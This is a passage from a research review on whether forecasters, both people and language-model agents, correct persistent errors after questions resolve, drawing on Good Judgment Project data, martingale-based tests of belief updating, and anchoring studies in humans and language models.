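Complete transcripts worked best for Kimi K3, but for Claude Opus 5 they were about as good as written lessons. Results also varied by task in *Seq@K*, where replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered success by 14.4 percentage points on a set of medical questions but hardly changed it on coding. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) compared more than ten memory methods on sequences of tasks in *Evo-Memory*, telling the agent after each task whether it had been correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score on single-answer tasks was 0.54 without memory, 0.59 when it saw records of similar past tasks, and 0.48 with the worst method,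 Agent Workflow Memory. These gains could come from copying a useful solution, so they don't show that the model corrected a bias.

Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes, which may help explain its poor results in games where a failed move reveals a hidden rule. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that keeping only successful attempts gave the best average result, but for fixing software bugs, the best transcripts-only version also kept failures. A forecaster needs both successes and failures, because keeping only the forecasts that turned out well would remove the errors that reveal its bias.

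## Results from forecasting tournaments and resolved real-world questions

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems predict real events and later learn what happened, so the records might show whether forecasters correct their errors. The Good Judgment Project, a US research team, collected some of the largest such records from 2011 to 2015, while competing in a tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. They could revise their forecasts until a question closed, and they could see their own Brier scores and a leader board.

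Every group of forecasters received this feedback, so the project can't show how much the feedback helped. It did test other ways to improve forecasts.

### Training, teams and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people, for example, to consider how often similar events had happened. The table shows second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for yes and for no, so these figures are twice what they would be on the scale used so far.

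| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the scores of people who worked alone by 0.02 to 0.04, and teamwork lowered the scores of untrained people by 0.07 to 0.10. Because people were assigned at random, this is good evidence that training and teamwork improved accuracy. But neither result shows that people learned from resolved questions, because the training came before the forecasts and team members mostly helped each other by sharing news and arguments while questions were still open.

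*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. The forecasters were well calibrated overall, with average overconfidence of 3 percentage points. Training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1 point. Moore and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier long-term survey in which political experts remained overconfident. Those experts lacked timely, clear feedback, but they also lacked training, practice and rewards for accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

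The project's most direct evidence on learning from experience comes from comparing new and returning forecasters. Having taken part in a previous year did not significantly improve accuracy. Trained forecasters were also still more accurate than untrained ones at the end of each year, so months of receiving scores had not closed the gap. These results are limited evidence of a failure to learn, because trained and untrained forecasters could have learned equally from their scores, and forecasters learn little about a Russian missile test from a question about a no-fly zone in Syria.

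The superforecasters in the table were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, and the project put them in five teams of 12. If their first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back toward the average, but they didn't. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that performance didn't fall back after another round of selection either. This is evidence of lasting skill, but not of how people acquired it. Because the project put all the top forecasters in elite teams, the effect of selecting them can't be separated from the effect of the teams. They were also exceptionally engaged, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

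### Frequent, small updates

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their forecasts on 481 questions. They repeatedly split the questions in half at random and measured each person's habits on one half and accuracy on the other, to avoid explaining people's scores by their behavior on the same questions.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
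|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (Brier score 0.39) | 2.8 (0.33) |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points (0.33) | 31 points (0.39) |
| Share of forecasts that repeated the last one | 1% (0.35) | 37% (0.37) |

These predictions come from a regression and are for an untrained forecaster who is average in other respects. The two strongest habits were updating often and making small revisions. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much better, probably because they kept up with the news. People who made small revisions had better forecasts from the start and therefore had less to correct.

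On average, people reacted to news by nearly the right amount, so the second result doesn't mean that everyone should revise less. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with larger or smaller revisions, making revisions 20–30% larger improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%.

Individual habits and abilities were stable. Forecasters' Brier scores on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.75 with their scores on the other half. Brier scores measure the size of errors but not their direction, so this correlation doesn't show that a forecaster's errors persisted in one direction. A person could score poorly on both halves because they overestimate the probability of every event, or because they know little about world affairs and miss in both directions.

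### Errors from one question to the next

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a tournament forecaster's signed errors on resolved questions predict their errors on later ones. Such a test could miss overconfidence if it used only the usual forecast error. If someone says 90% for events that happen 80% of the time and 10% for events that happen 20% of the time, their errors average −0.1 on the first kind of question and +0.1 on the second, so they cancel out. Recoding each question so that a yes means the answer the forecaster thought more likely makes the errors average −0.1 on both, which reveals the overconfidence. The test should also use the original coding, which helps find people who expect too much change.

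The errors are also hard to detect because they are small compared with the randomness of the outcomes. If a forecaster is right 80% of the time and overconfident by 3 points, a test needs about 1,400 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Forecasters in Atanasov and colleagues' sample attempted an average of 113. The test would therefore have to combine many forecasters and allow for shocks that affect everyone who answers the same question.

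### Why a rational forecast can drift

Researchers have done more work on revisions of a single forecast, the subject of Nordhaus's tests. A forecast that falls day after day can be rational, even though it looks like a slow reaction to news. A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of a question about whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will come up zero at least once.

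The correct probability of at least one zero in ten rolls starts at 65.1%. If no zeros come up, it falls to 61.3% after the first roll, to 10% before the last, and finally to 0%. The first roll has a 90% chance of lowering the forecast by 3.9 points and a 10% chance of raising it by 34.9 points, so the expected change is zero, as the martingale property requires. Until a zero comes up, the next change is always more likely to be a fall than a rise, even though its expected value is zero. In 35% of cases no zero comes up and the forecast falls ten times in a row.

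A similar thing happened in the Good Judgment Project. In September 2011 it asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, even worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Lowering the forecast was still reasonable, because it would have improved the score on most questions of this kind.

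Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that drift is common, even without a deadline, because the possible changes are often skewed. A forecaster at 80% might have a five-in-six chance of rising to 84% and a one-in-six chance of dropping to 60%. The average is still 80%, but an upward change is more likely. If the forecaster is right about the event, as it expects to be, later evidence will usually support the outcome it already favors.

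The test must therefore include questions that resolved both ways, since looking only at the die games without a zero would make every forecaster seem slow. It should also use probabilities rather than log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which some forecasters prefer. In the 80% example, the log-odds start at 1.39 but average 1.45 after the next change, so a rational forecast would appear biased.

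### Correlated changes on Metaculus

If a forecast is a martingale, one day's change should not predict the next day's when averaged over many questions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, using the median forecast that Metaculus shows the public. Overall, a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next, whereas one would expect another rise if forecasters were slow to update.

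Random noise probably explains much of this. Suppose the best forecast typically changes by 2 points a day, and the published median also varies randomly around it by 1 point. The correlation between successive changes will then be −1/(4 + 2), or about −0.17. Consistent with this explanation, the correlation was less negative on questions with more forecasters. On those with the most forecasters, it seemed to be slightly positive (roughly 0.1, estimated by eye), but this momentum disappeared after two days, and the analyst was not fully convinced that it existed.

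Even a positive correlation would not show that individuals update gradually. If a few people a day return to the site to change their forecasts after news breaks, the median will move gradually even though each person updates all at once.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed the test of excess movement that Akke and colleagues applied to language models. The test uses a rule that follows from the martingale property: the squared changes in a belief should on average equal the fall in its uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p).

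1. Because q averages p, the expected squared change is E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p².
2. The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)].
3. Multiplying this out gives p − p² − E[q] + E[q²]. Since E[q] = p, this is also E[q²] − p².

Uncertainty is zero at resolution, so total movement, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should equal, on average, the uncertainty of the first forecast. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. If they make ten moves between 50% and 60% and are back at 50% when the answer arrives, their movement is 0.35, which is more than expected. If the evidence justifies 90% but they only go up to 60%, their movement averages 0.19, which is less than expected.

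The tester calculates the difference for each question and checks whether the average differs from zero. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) notes that the test works without knowing what evidence people saw or how informative it was. The paper also compares results at different times before resolution, using the time remaining as a rough guide to the strength of the evidence.

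With only one forecast per question, the movement is the Brier score on the zero-to-one scale, and the fall in uncertainty is the expected score if the forecaster's probabilities are right. Forecaster B from the first section, who always says 60% when 40% of the answers are yes, has an average movement of 0.28 and an initial uncertainty of 0.24, so it fails the test. But a forecaster who always says 50% passes even if every answer is yes, because its movement and initial uncertainty are both exactly 0.25.

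If each stated belief contains independent noise with variance σ², every revision adds 2σ² to the average excess movement. Ten revisions with a noise standard deviation of 5 percentage points add 0.05, a fifth of all the movement that should occur from a starting forecast of 50%. Akke and colleagues note that the noise in one forecast affects the revisions just before and after it, with opposite signs. A rational forecaster's successive revisions will therefore have a covariance of −σ², which the tester can use to estimate the noise and subtract it.

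### The Martingale Score

The Martingale Score is the slope from a regression of the change in a belief on the initial belief. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern that *Martingale Score* calls belief entrenchment. The researchers had a separate model, GPT-4o, estimate the probability expressed at each step of a model's reasoning. Its estimates had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters.

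The study used forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The table shows each model's scores per reasoning step when it reasoned alone.

| Model | No special instructions | Told to question its initial view | Told to stick to its initial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
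| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

All 18 scores were positive, and 15 were significantly different from zero. The effect of a single step is small but can add up over a long chain of reasoning. With DeepSeek V3's score of 0.034, a belief that starts at 80% changes by about 2 points more than one that starts at 20%. When two copies of a model debated the question, none of the scores was significant and most were negative. Entrenchment was stronger on contested value questions than on forecasts.

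Across models and prompts, Martingale Scores farther from zero were associated with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. For models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. *Martingale Score* describes this link as causal, but the evidence is a correlation between setups, with statistical controls. A weaker model might reason in a more entrenched way and also forecast badly for other reasons.

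A positive score also doesn't show whether the initial or the revised forecasts were wrong. Suppose a model first gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. If reasoning corrects this underconfidence by moving the forecasts to 80% and 20%, the Martingale Score is 2, far higher than any in the table, yet the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16.

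The models in this study never saw how any question resolved and did not search for new evidence, so the scores measure reasoning within a question, not learning from earlier ones.

### Notes that steady a forecast

Tao and colleagues came closer to real forecasting in ForecastGym. Every two days in September 2026, they collected search results for 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. After the questions closed, they gave the search results, in the order collected, to language models released before the collection began. The table shows how Gemini 3.8 Flash performed with different kinds of memory.

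| What the model kept from earlier dates | Average Brier score | Average change between dates | Changes in the same direction as the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last forecast, its rationale and notes | 0.228 | 4.5 points | 59% |
| Last forecast and its rationale | 0.232 | 4.9 points | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.237 | 8.4 points | 50% |
| All earlier search results | 0.232 | 5.9 points | 49% |
| A keyword search of earlier results | 0.241 | 7.5 points | 46% |

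Using notes nearly halved the changes in the model's forecasts compared with no memory, but improved the average Brier score by only about 0.01. Forecasts made with notes were about as accurate as those made by rereading everything, and required processing half as much text. Without memory, the model's forecasts moved more than the market price and in the same direction only half the time, so much of the extra movement was probably noise.

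Steadier forecasts can also preserve a mistake. Before the Norwegian central bank's September decision, all four models kept emphasizing softer inflation in their notes. Their probabilities for a rate increase drifted down while the market's rose, and the bank raised rates. This error persisted within a single question. The models made no forecasts knowing how earlier questions had resolved, so the study cannot show whether they would have repeated the error on later ones.

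The final forecasts show how recent models compare with the market.

| Forecaster | Final Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

(OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only after the questions had resolved, but its forecasts without search results gave no sign that it knew the answers.)

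The average forecast of the four earlier models was as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Tao and colleagues found that missing public information accounted for almost three times as much of the largest gaps as misreading did. Shifting every forecast up or down would therefore help little. Claude Sonnet 5's error was easier to correct, because events to which it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. An agent with a list of its resolved forecasts could have noticed this.

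### Memory built from resolved questions

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two kinds of notes for each narrow category of question. One lists factors that help predict the answer, along with misleading signs, and the other contains advice on how confident to be. After a week's questions resolve, the agent analyzes each one again using evidence from after the event, compares this analysis with its original reasoning and revises the notes. It then uses the revised notes on new questions.

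Over four weeks, the system was tested on questions from two forecasting benchmarks, Prophet Arena and FutureX. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so they are not comparable with those from ForecastGym.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Written reflections (Reflexion) | ForecastCompass, never updated | ForecastCompass, updated weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
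| GPT-5 Mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5 Mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

This is the best evidence here that resolved questions can help a language model forecast different questions later. In three of the four cases, however, most of the improvement came from the initial notes. Across all four, weekly updates accounted for 11% to 54% of the improvement. Reflexion received the same outcomes but helped GPT-5 Mini on only one benchmark, so how an agent records its lessons matters too.

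Notes one model wrote also improved the other's forecasts, which suggests that the notes contain useful knowledge about the questions and may not work by correcting the agent's own bias. For example, an agent predicting an app's rank might learn from them to check the app's recent momentum instead of its general popularity. On FutureX, the notes reduced GPT-5 Mini's average calibration error from 26 to 20 percentage points, but this measure doesn't show the direction of the errors. Repeating the experiment with notes based on false outcomes would show how much the true outcomes contributed, and signed errors for each category would show whether particular biases disappeared.

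### Training on resolved questions

Resolved questions can also be used to update a model's weights. In the comparison of scoring rules described earlier, Turtel and colleagues rewarded a model for the accuracy of its probabilities. If the penalty is the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the forecast and y the answer, the change in p that reduces it fastest is proportional to the forecast error, y − p. Training with the Brier score so resembles adjusting each forecast by a fraction of the latest error, except that a change to the weights also affects forecasts on other subjects.

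The calibration errors of 4 to 10 percentage points that remained after that training do not show how quickly the model learned. To measure this, a tester would train on the questions in date order and have each new version forecast the next batch before training on the answers. The signed errors from successive batches would form the sequence to test. If the training shuffles or repeats the questions, there is no such sequence. The tester should also check the average error for each subject, since an earlier section showed that fine-tuning on stock returns can reduce one bias and create another.

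### What leaderboards leave out

Most AI forecasting leaderboards cannot show whether a model learns from its errors, because they usually send each question as a separate request, without the model's earlier forecasts or their outcomes.

Another obstacle is that a leaderboard may be testing a different model by the time enough questions have resolved. The Good Judgment Project's questions in its first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 82 days after GPT-5.6 Terra. Joining the two models' errors into one series would mix the effects of learning with those of changing models. ForecastGym avoids long delays by using questions that close within 14 days, but it replays each one separately.

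Researchers could run a first test on people by reanalyzing the Good Judgment Project's individual forecasts, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues planned to make public after the tournament. For each person, they would need the date and probability of every forecast, the outcome, and the date when the person could first see their score. They could then check whether a person's average error on already resolved questions predicts the error of their first forecast on a new one. Using only first forecasts would keep later news about the same question from affecting the comparison.

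The dated forecasts and answers from FutureSim, described in the first section, are the most suitable existing record for AI systems, because its agents could read each answer after its question resolved. ForecastGym's saved search results would support a new experiment. A tester could replay the 144 settled questions in date order, adding true answers to the agent's notes in one run and false ones in another. Few answers would arrive early, because only 23 of the original 150 questions closed within five days. Of those 150, 109 were about sports and culture. Later batches would provide longer sequences, as long as the models had finished training before the events.

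## Human anchoring as a comparison

Anchoring is the pull of an initial or irrelevant number on a later estimate. Psychologists have studied it in people for half a century, and it is one possible reason an AI system's forecasts might keep missing in the same direction.

*Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) describes the classic anchoring experiment. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to produce the number 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people given 10 and 45% for people given 65. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, here 20/55, or 0.36. It is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if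 their estimates move one for one with it.

One of several rival explanations for anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value. Suppose someone finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible. If they start from 10%, they stop at 25%, and if they start from 65%, they stop at 45%. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes this theory but notes that psychologists still don't fully understand why anchoring happens. If the theory is right, feedback should weaken anchoring by narrowing the plausible range. Once the person knows the answer is between 30% and 34%, the starting point can change their estimate by at most 4 percentage points.

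Another explanation is that comparing the answer with the anchor brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* derives a prediction from this account. Someone who considers whether a place's average annual temperature is above a high number will think of hot days. If the next question is about the average summer temperature, they would think of hot days anyway, so the high anchor may have no effect. A low anchor should still reduce their estimate.

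People may also treat the anchor as a hint, which is reasonable if whoever mentioned it probably knows something. If so, they should stop using it once feedback shows that it is worthless. But this can't be the whole explanation. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reports five studies showing that uninformative numbers can influence people who pay enough attention to them, even if nobody asks them to compare the number with the answer.

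### Fixed and moving anchors

Suppose the right answer is always 100. One forecaster always adjusts halfway from a fixed anchor of 60 to the right answer, so it forecasts 80 every time. Another also starts at 80, but it anchors on its own last forecast and adjusts that by a quarter of the latest error.

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a fixed anchor | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
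| Error with a moving anchor | +20 | +15 | +11.3 | +8.4 | +6.3 | +4.7 |

The fixed anchor causes a constant bias, which the mean-error test can detect but the ordinary autocorrelation cannot. The moving anchor causes errors that decline slowly, and the autocorrelation of its six errors is 0.47. If the outcomes also varied at random, this decline would be hard to see after the first dozen forecasts. The ideal learner also starts from its last forecast, so doing this is a problem only if the errors shrink more slowly than the ideal learner's.

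Both tests can also fail to detect anchoring. If the first forecaster's anchor is randomly 60 or 140 on each question, its errors are +20 or −20. These errors average zero and are uncorrelated, even though the anchor causes all of them. To detect the anchoring, the tester has to record the anchors and regress the errors on them. Here the slope is −0.5, because each point added to the anchor raises the forecast, and so lowers the error, by half a point.

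### Repeated forecasts with feedback

The most direct evidence on whether people learn to resist an anchor comes from *Anchoring* (Meub, Proeger and Bizer, 2013). The study used a repeated forecasting game in which participants received feedback and could work out the unbiased forecast. The 455 participants made more than 5,000 forecasts, or about 11 each. When they were not paid for accuracy, 42% of forecasts were rational without an anchor and 15% with one. Learning did not reduce the bias, even with feedback.

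Paying participants for accuracy reduced the average bias by two-thirds. Making the task more complex doubled the bias, and increasing the underlying risk quadrupled it. If the added risk made the outcomes more random, each answer would also have been less informative, which might have made learning harder.

The journal version, *Can anchoring explain biased forecasts?* (Meub and Proeger, 2016), makes more cautious claims. It reports that learning reduced the bias in some conditions and that payment helped only on simple tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that anchoring can persist despite feedback, but not that feedback never helps.

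Anchors also reduced the variance of the forecasts. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, a study of 732 people, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) similarly found that anchors narrowed the spread of each person's own beliefs as well as shifting their average. A narrower spread could slow learning, as a narrower prior does for the learner at the weather station.

### Estimating how long a task will take

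Lorko and colleagues studied repeated estimates without feedback. Their 93 participants forecast how long a task would take and then did it, three times in all. Each time, they judged whether statements comparing two numbers were true until they had given 400 correct answers. One group had to say, before the first round only, whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, and another whether it would take more or less than 20. Participants had no clocks and never learned how long they had taken. The table shows the average errors in seconds (actual time minus forecast).

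| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor (3 minutes) | +358 | +174 | +110 |
| No anchor | +164 | +21 | +4 |
| High anchor (20 minutes) | −77 | −136 | −115 |

Only about half of the low-anchor group's large improvement came from better forecasts, and the rest came from working faster. Its average forecast rose by 127 seconds from the first round to the third, while the average time the task took fell by 120 seconds. In the high-anchor group, working faster increased the error. Between the first two rounds, its members became 119 seconds faster but reduced their forecasts by only 59 seconds.

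Comparing the two groups' forecasts removes most of this effect, because anchors did not significantly change how fast people worked. The groups' average forecasts differed by 475 seconds in the first round, 337 in the second and 255 in the third. This difference shrank by 29% and then by 24%, much like the moving anchor in the earlier table.

Participants had no feedback, so these errors do not show that they ignored it. Their own sense of the time could not correct the errors either, because it roughly matched their forecasts. In the third round, the low-anchor group forecast an average of 520 seconds and afterwards thought the task had taken 493. The high-anchor group forecast 775 seconds and thought it had taken 793. The task actually took both groups between 600 and 660 seconds on average.

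Lorko and colleagues also report "self-anchoring" among people who saw no anchor. Those whose first forecast was in the lower half had a median forecast of 330 seconds in the first round and 420 in the third. For those in the upper half, the medians were 800 and 710, although both groups took about equally long to complete the task. This doesn't prove that the first forecast influenced the later ones, because some people may have a lasting tendency to underestimate time. The comparison of low and high anchors avoids this problem because Lorko and colleagues assigned the anchors at random.

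They left out feedback because they expected it to eliminate the anchoring effect, but acknowledged that this still needed testing. An earlier version of the paper, *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2018), cites some indirect support, a 2014 study in which just prompting people to assess their own accuracy reduced their later errors. Past durations would also have helped in the experiment itself. Using the average time from the second round as everyone's forecast for the third would have given an average miss of 128 seconds, compared with 227 for people's own forecasts. In a follow-up, *Improving the accuracy of project schedules*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang gave participants a historical average, which reduced their bias whether they saw it before or after making their first estimate.

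A historical average is close to the summary arm described earlier, because the researcher has already done the calculation. Participants in Meub and colleagues' game had to draw their own conclusions from individual results, which may be one reason they learned so little.

### A prediction game and a forecasting market

*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2022) studied anchoring among people who did not know they were in an experiment. Over a month, 549 players of a mobile game made about 13,000 predictions on subjects such as share prices and flight times. Everyone saw one hint per question and could unlock a second, which was either a low or a high value, chosen at random. For Tesla's share price, the second hint was the previous Tuesday's low of $326.00 or high of $343.55. Predictions differed significantly between players shown the low value and those shown the high value on all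 but one of the 42 standard questions.

Frequent players were about as susceptible to anchoring as casual ones, which Yasseri and Reher interpret as a lack of learning. This is weak evidence because the comparison is between different people, not between the same people's early and late predictions. Learning one share price also wouldn't show a player how much weight to give a hint about a flight. It is also unclear how much feedback players had between questions. The game normally gives players feedback on their accuracy, but Yasseri and Reher state that the correct answers came out only after the experiment was over.

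The hints were also true, so using them made some sense. Tesla's price turned out to be $310.86, so players who moved toward the low hint did better than those who moved toward the high one. On 12 other questions, the second hint was an invented prediction by a member of the game's staff. These hints had a larger effect, as one would expect if players partly treated the numbers as information.

An anchor can also influence a whole market. Xiao (2024), in *Initial anchors and limited information in learning-to-forecast experiments*, gave participants an initial anchor so that their first expectations would be similar and sessions would be easier to compare. In some sessions, participants saw only the latest market outcome instead of the full history. Prices behaved the same way in both cases, so Xiao concluded that people rely mainly on a few recent observations.

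People who disregard most of their history could keep a small fixed bias indefinitely, even though they respond to every new result. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are always 2 above the expected outcome, and outcomes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10. The forecaster can learn almost nothing about the bias from the latest error alone, but the average of 100 errors has a standard error of only 1.

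### Anchoring in language models

Language models are also susceptible to anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. Sixty used the classic procedure, such as asking whether Norway had more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it had. The other 40 mentioned an irrelevant number first. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican came after a mention of a slot machine stopping on 114. Between 22% and 61% of the questions showed a clear effect, depending on the model.

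The average anchoring index on the 60 classic questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.62 across models, compared with the 0.4 to 0.6 that Huang and colleagues give for people. But they ignored the sign of the index on each question, so movement away from the anchor also counted as anchoring. This may make the models' anchoring look more like people's than it is.

A number in the prompt might affect a model just because it makes the text longer or stranger. To check for this, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) compared each prompt with a version in which X's of the same token length replaced the number. All four small models tested shifted their answers toward the number. The most susceptible, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, shifted by 14% of the range of possible answers with low anchors and 20% with high ones.

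They also cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not their own answers were right. Feedback might therefore weaken anchoring by making a model more confident, without teaching it that the anchor is worthless.

Evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) had language models negotiate prices. As a buyer, the reasoning model QwQ lost less to a seller's anchor than Qwen2.5, the model it is based on. The two reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' study were the least susceptible, but they were also among the largest, so size could explain the result.

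In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) controlled for this in two of the seven models tested by turning each model's reasoning on and off. More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in any model. But these two models reasoned only briefly (no more than 620 tokens per answer on average for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 118 for GPT-5.1), and only five questions tested anchoring. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

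Restating the anchor may slightly reduce its effect. When Kraishan told the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring decreased on all five questions, by about a tenth on average, though the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Huang and colleagues' attempts to reduce anchoring had inconsistent results. Giving Llama 3.1 8B relevant background knowledge raised its share of anchored questions from 35% to 51%. Having it set a standard for its answer and then rethink reduced the share to 25%, but the same method had no effect on Qwen2.5 7B.

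Some apparent anchoring may be reasonable inference, as with the hints in the prediction game. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates anchoring from inference by giving recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same numbers presented either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. A model that treats anchors as evidence should follow the reliable source and ignore the random generator. If it follows both equally, it is not distinguishing useful numbers from useless ones.

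Nearly all of this work tests single answers. Jhang sent each question in a separate request, and the models in Kraishan's study received no feedback on whether an answer was right. The results show that an anchor can move a forecast, but not whether it would still do so after 20 corrections.

### Where the comparison with people fails

If language models generally shared human biases, results from psychology could help predict which of their errors would persist. Kraishan tested this with six biases. Positive scores in the table mean the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's do, and negative scores mean they shifted the opposite way. The largest possible shift is 1.

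| Bias | Average score | Same direction in all seven models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | −0.04 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | Yes |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | Yes |
| Framing (gains or losses) | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | Yes |

Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the same direction as in humans. There were five questions per bias, and only the reversal for framing was statistically significant, so the other negative scores are less certain. Still, finding one human bias in a model is weak evidence that it has the others.

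AI models may show human-like anchoring for different reasons than people do. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found that anchors usually shifted the answer probabilities of six small, older models in the same direction as they shift human answers, but warned that this does not mean the models share the mechanisms behind human anchoring.

People and language models also differ in memory, which affects how long an anchor persists. Lorko and colleagues' participants saw the anchor once, and its effect weakened over the next two rounds. If an anchor appears early in a language model's conversation, the exact number stays in the prompt and can affect every later forecast, so an anchor mentioned once may act as a fixed anchor. But a model that starts each question with an empty prompt and no notes cannot be anchored on its own last forecast, because it has no record of it.

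The warehouse test could measure how long an anchor lasts. Before the first shipment, the tester would ask the model a question. In half of the runs, theFquestion would be whether the manager overstates by more or less than 20 crates, and in the other half, by more or less than 100. The tester has already told the model that the average overstatement comes from a distribution centered on 60, so these numbers add no information and should not affect its forecasts. Any difference between the two sets of forecasts is anchoring, and its size at each of the 25 shipments shows how quickly feedback removes it.

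Running this test in three ways would help to identify the kind of anchor:

- If the anchor question stays in the prompt and the difference never shrinks, the number is acting as a fixed anchor.
- If the tester deletes the anchor question after the first forecast but leaves the model's old forecasts, a slowly shrinking difference suggests that the model is anchoring on those forecasts.
- If the tester deletes both and leaves only the reports and the auditor's counts, the two sets of prompts are identical, so any remaining difference must be due to chance.

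## Deciding what persistent error says about an agent

An agent's errors may persist even when none of the misleading causes described earlier applies: the agent received the answers in time, the world didn't change, and an ideal learner would have done better. The fault could then lie at almost any step between receiving an answer and making the next forecast. For example, the answer may never have been stored in the agent's memory, or the agent may have understood its bias but forecast as before. These faults need different repairs, some of them to the software around the model rather than to the model.

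### Finding the cause

The table lists six possible causes, the pattern each should produce and an experiment that would help to confirm it.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Further experiment |
|---|---|---|
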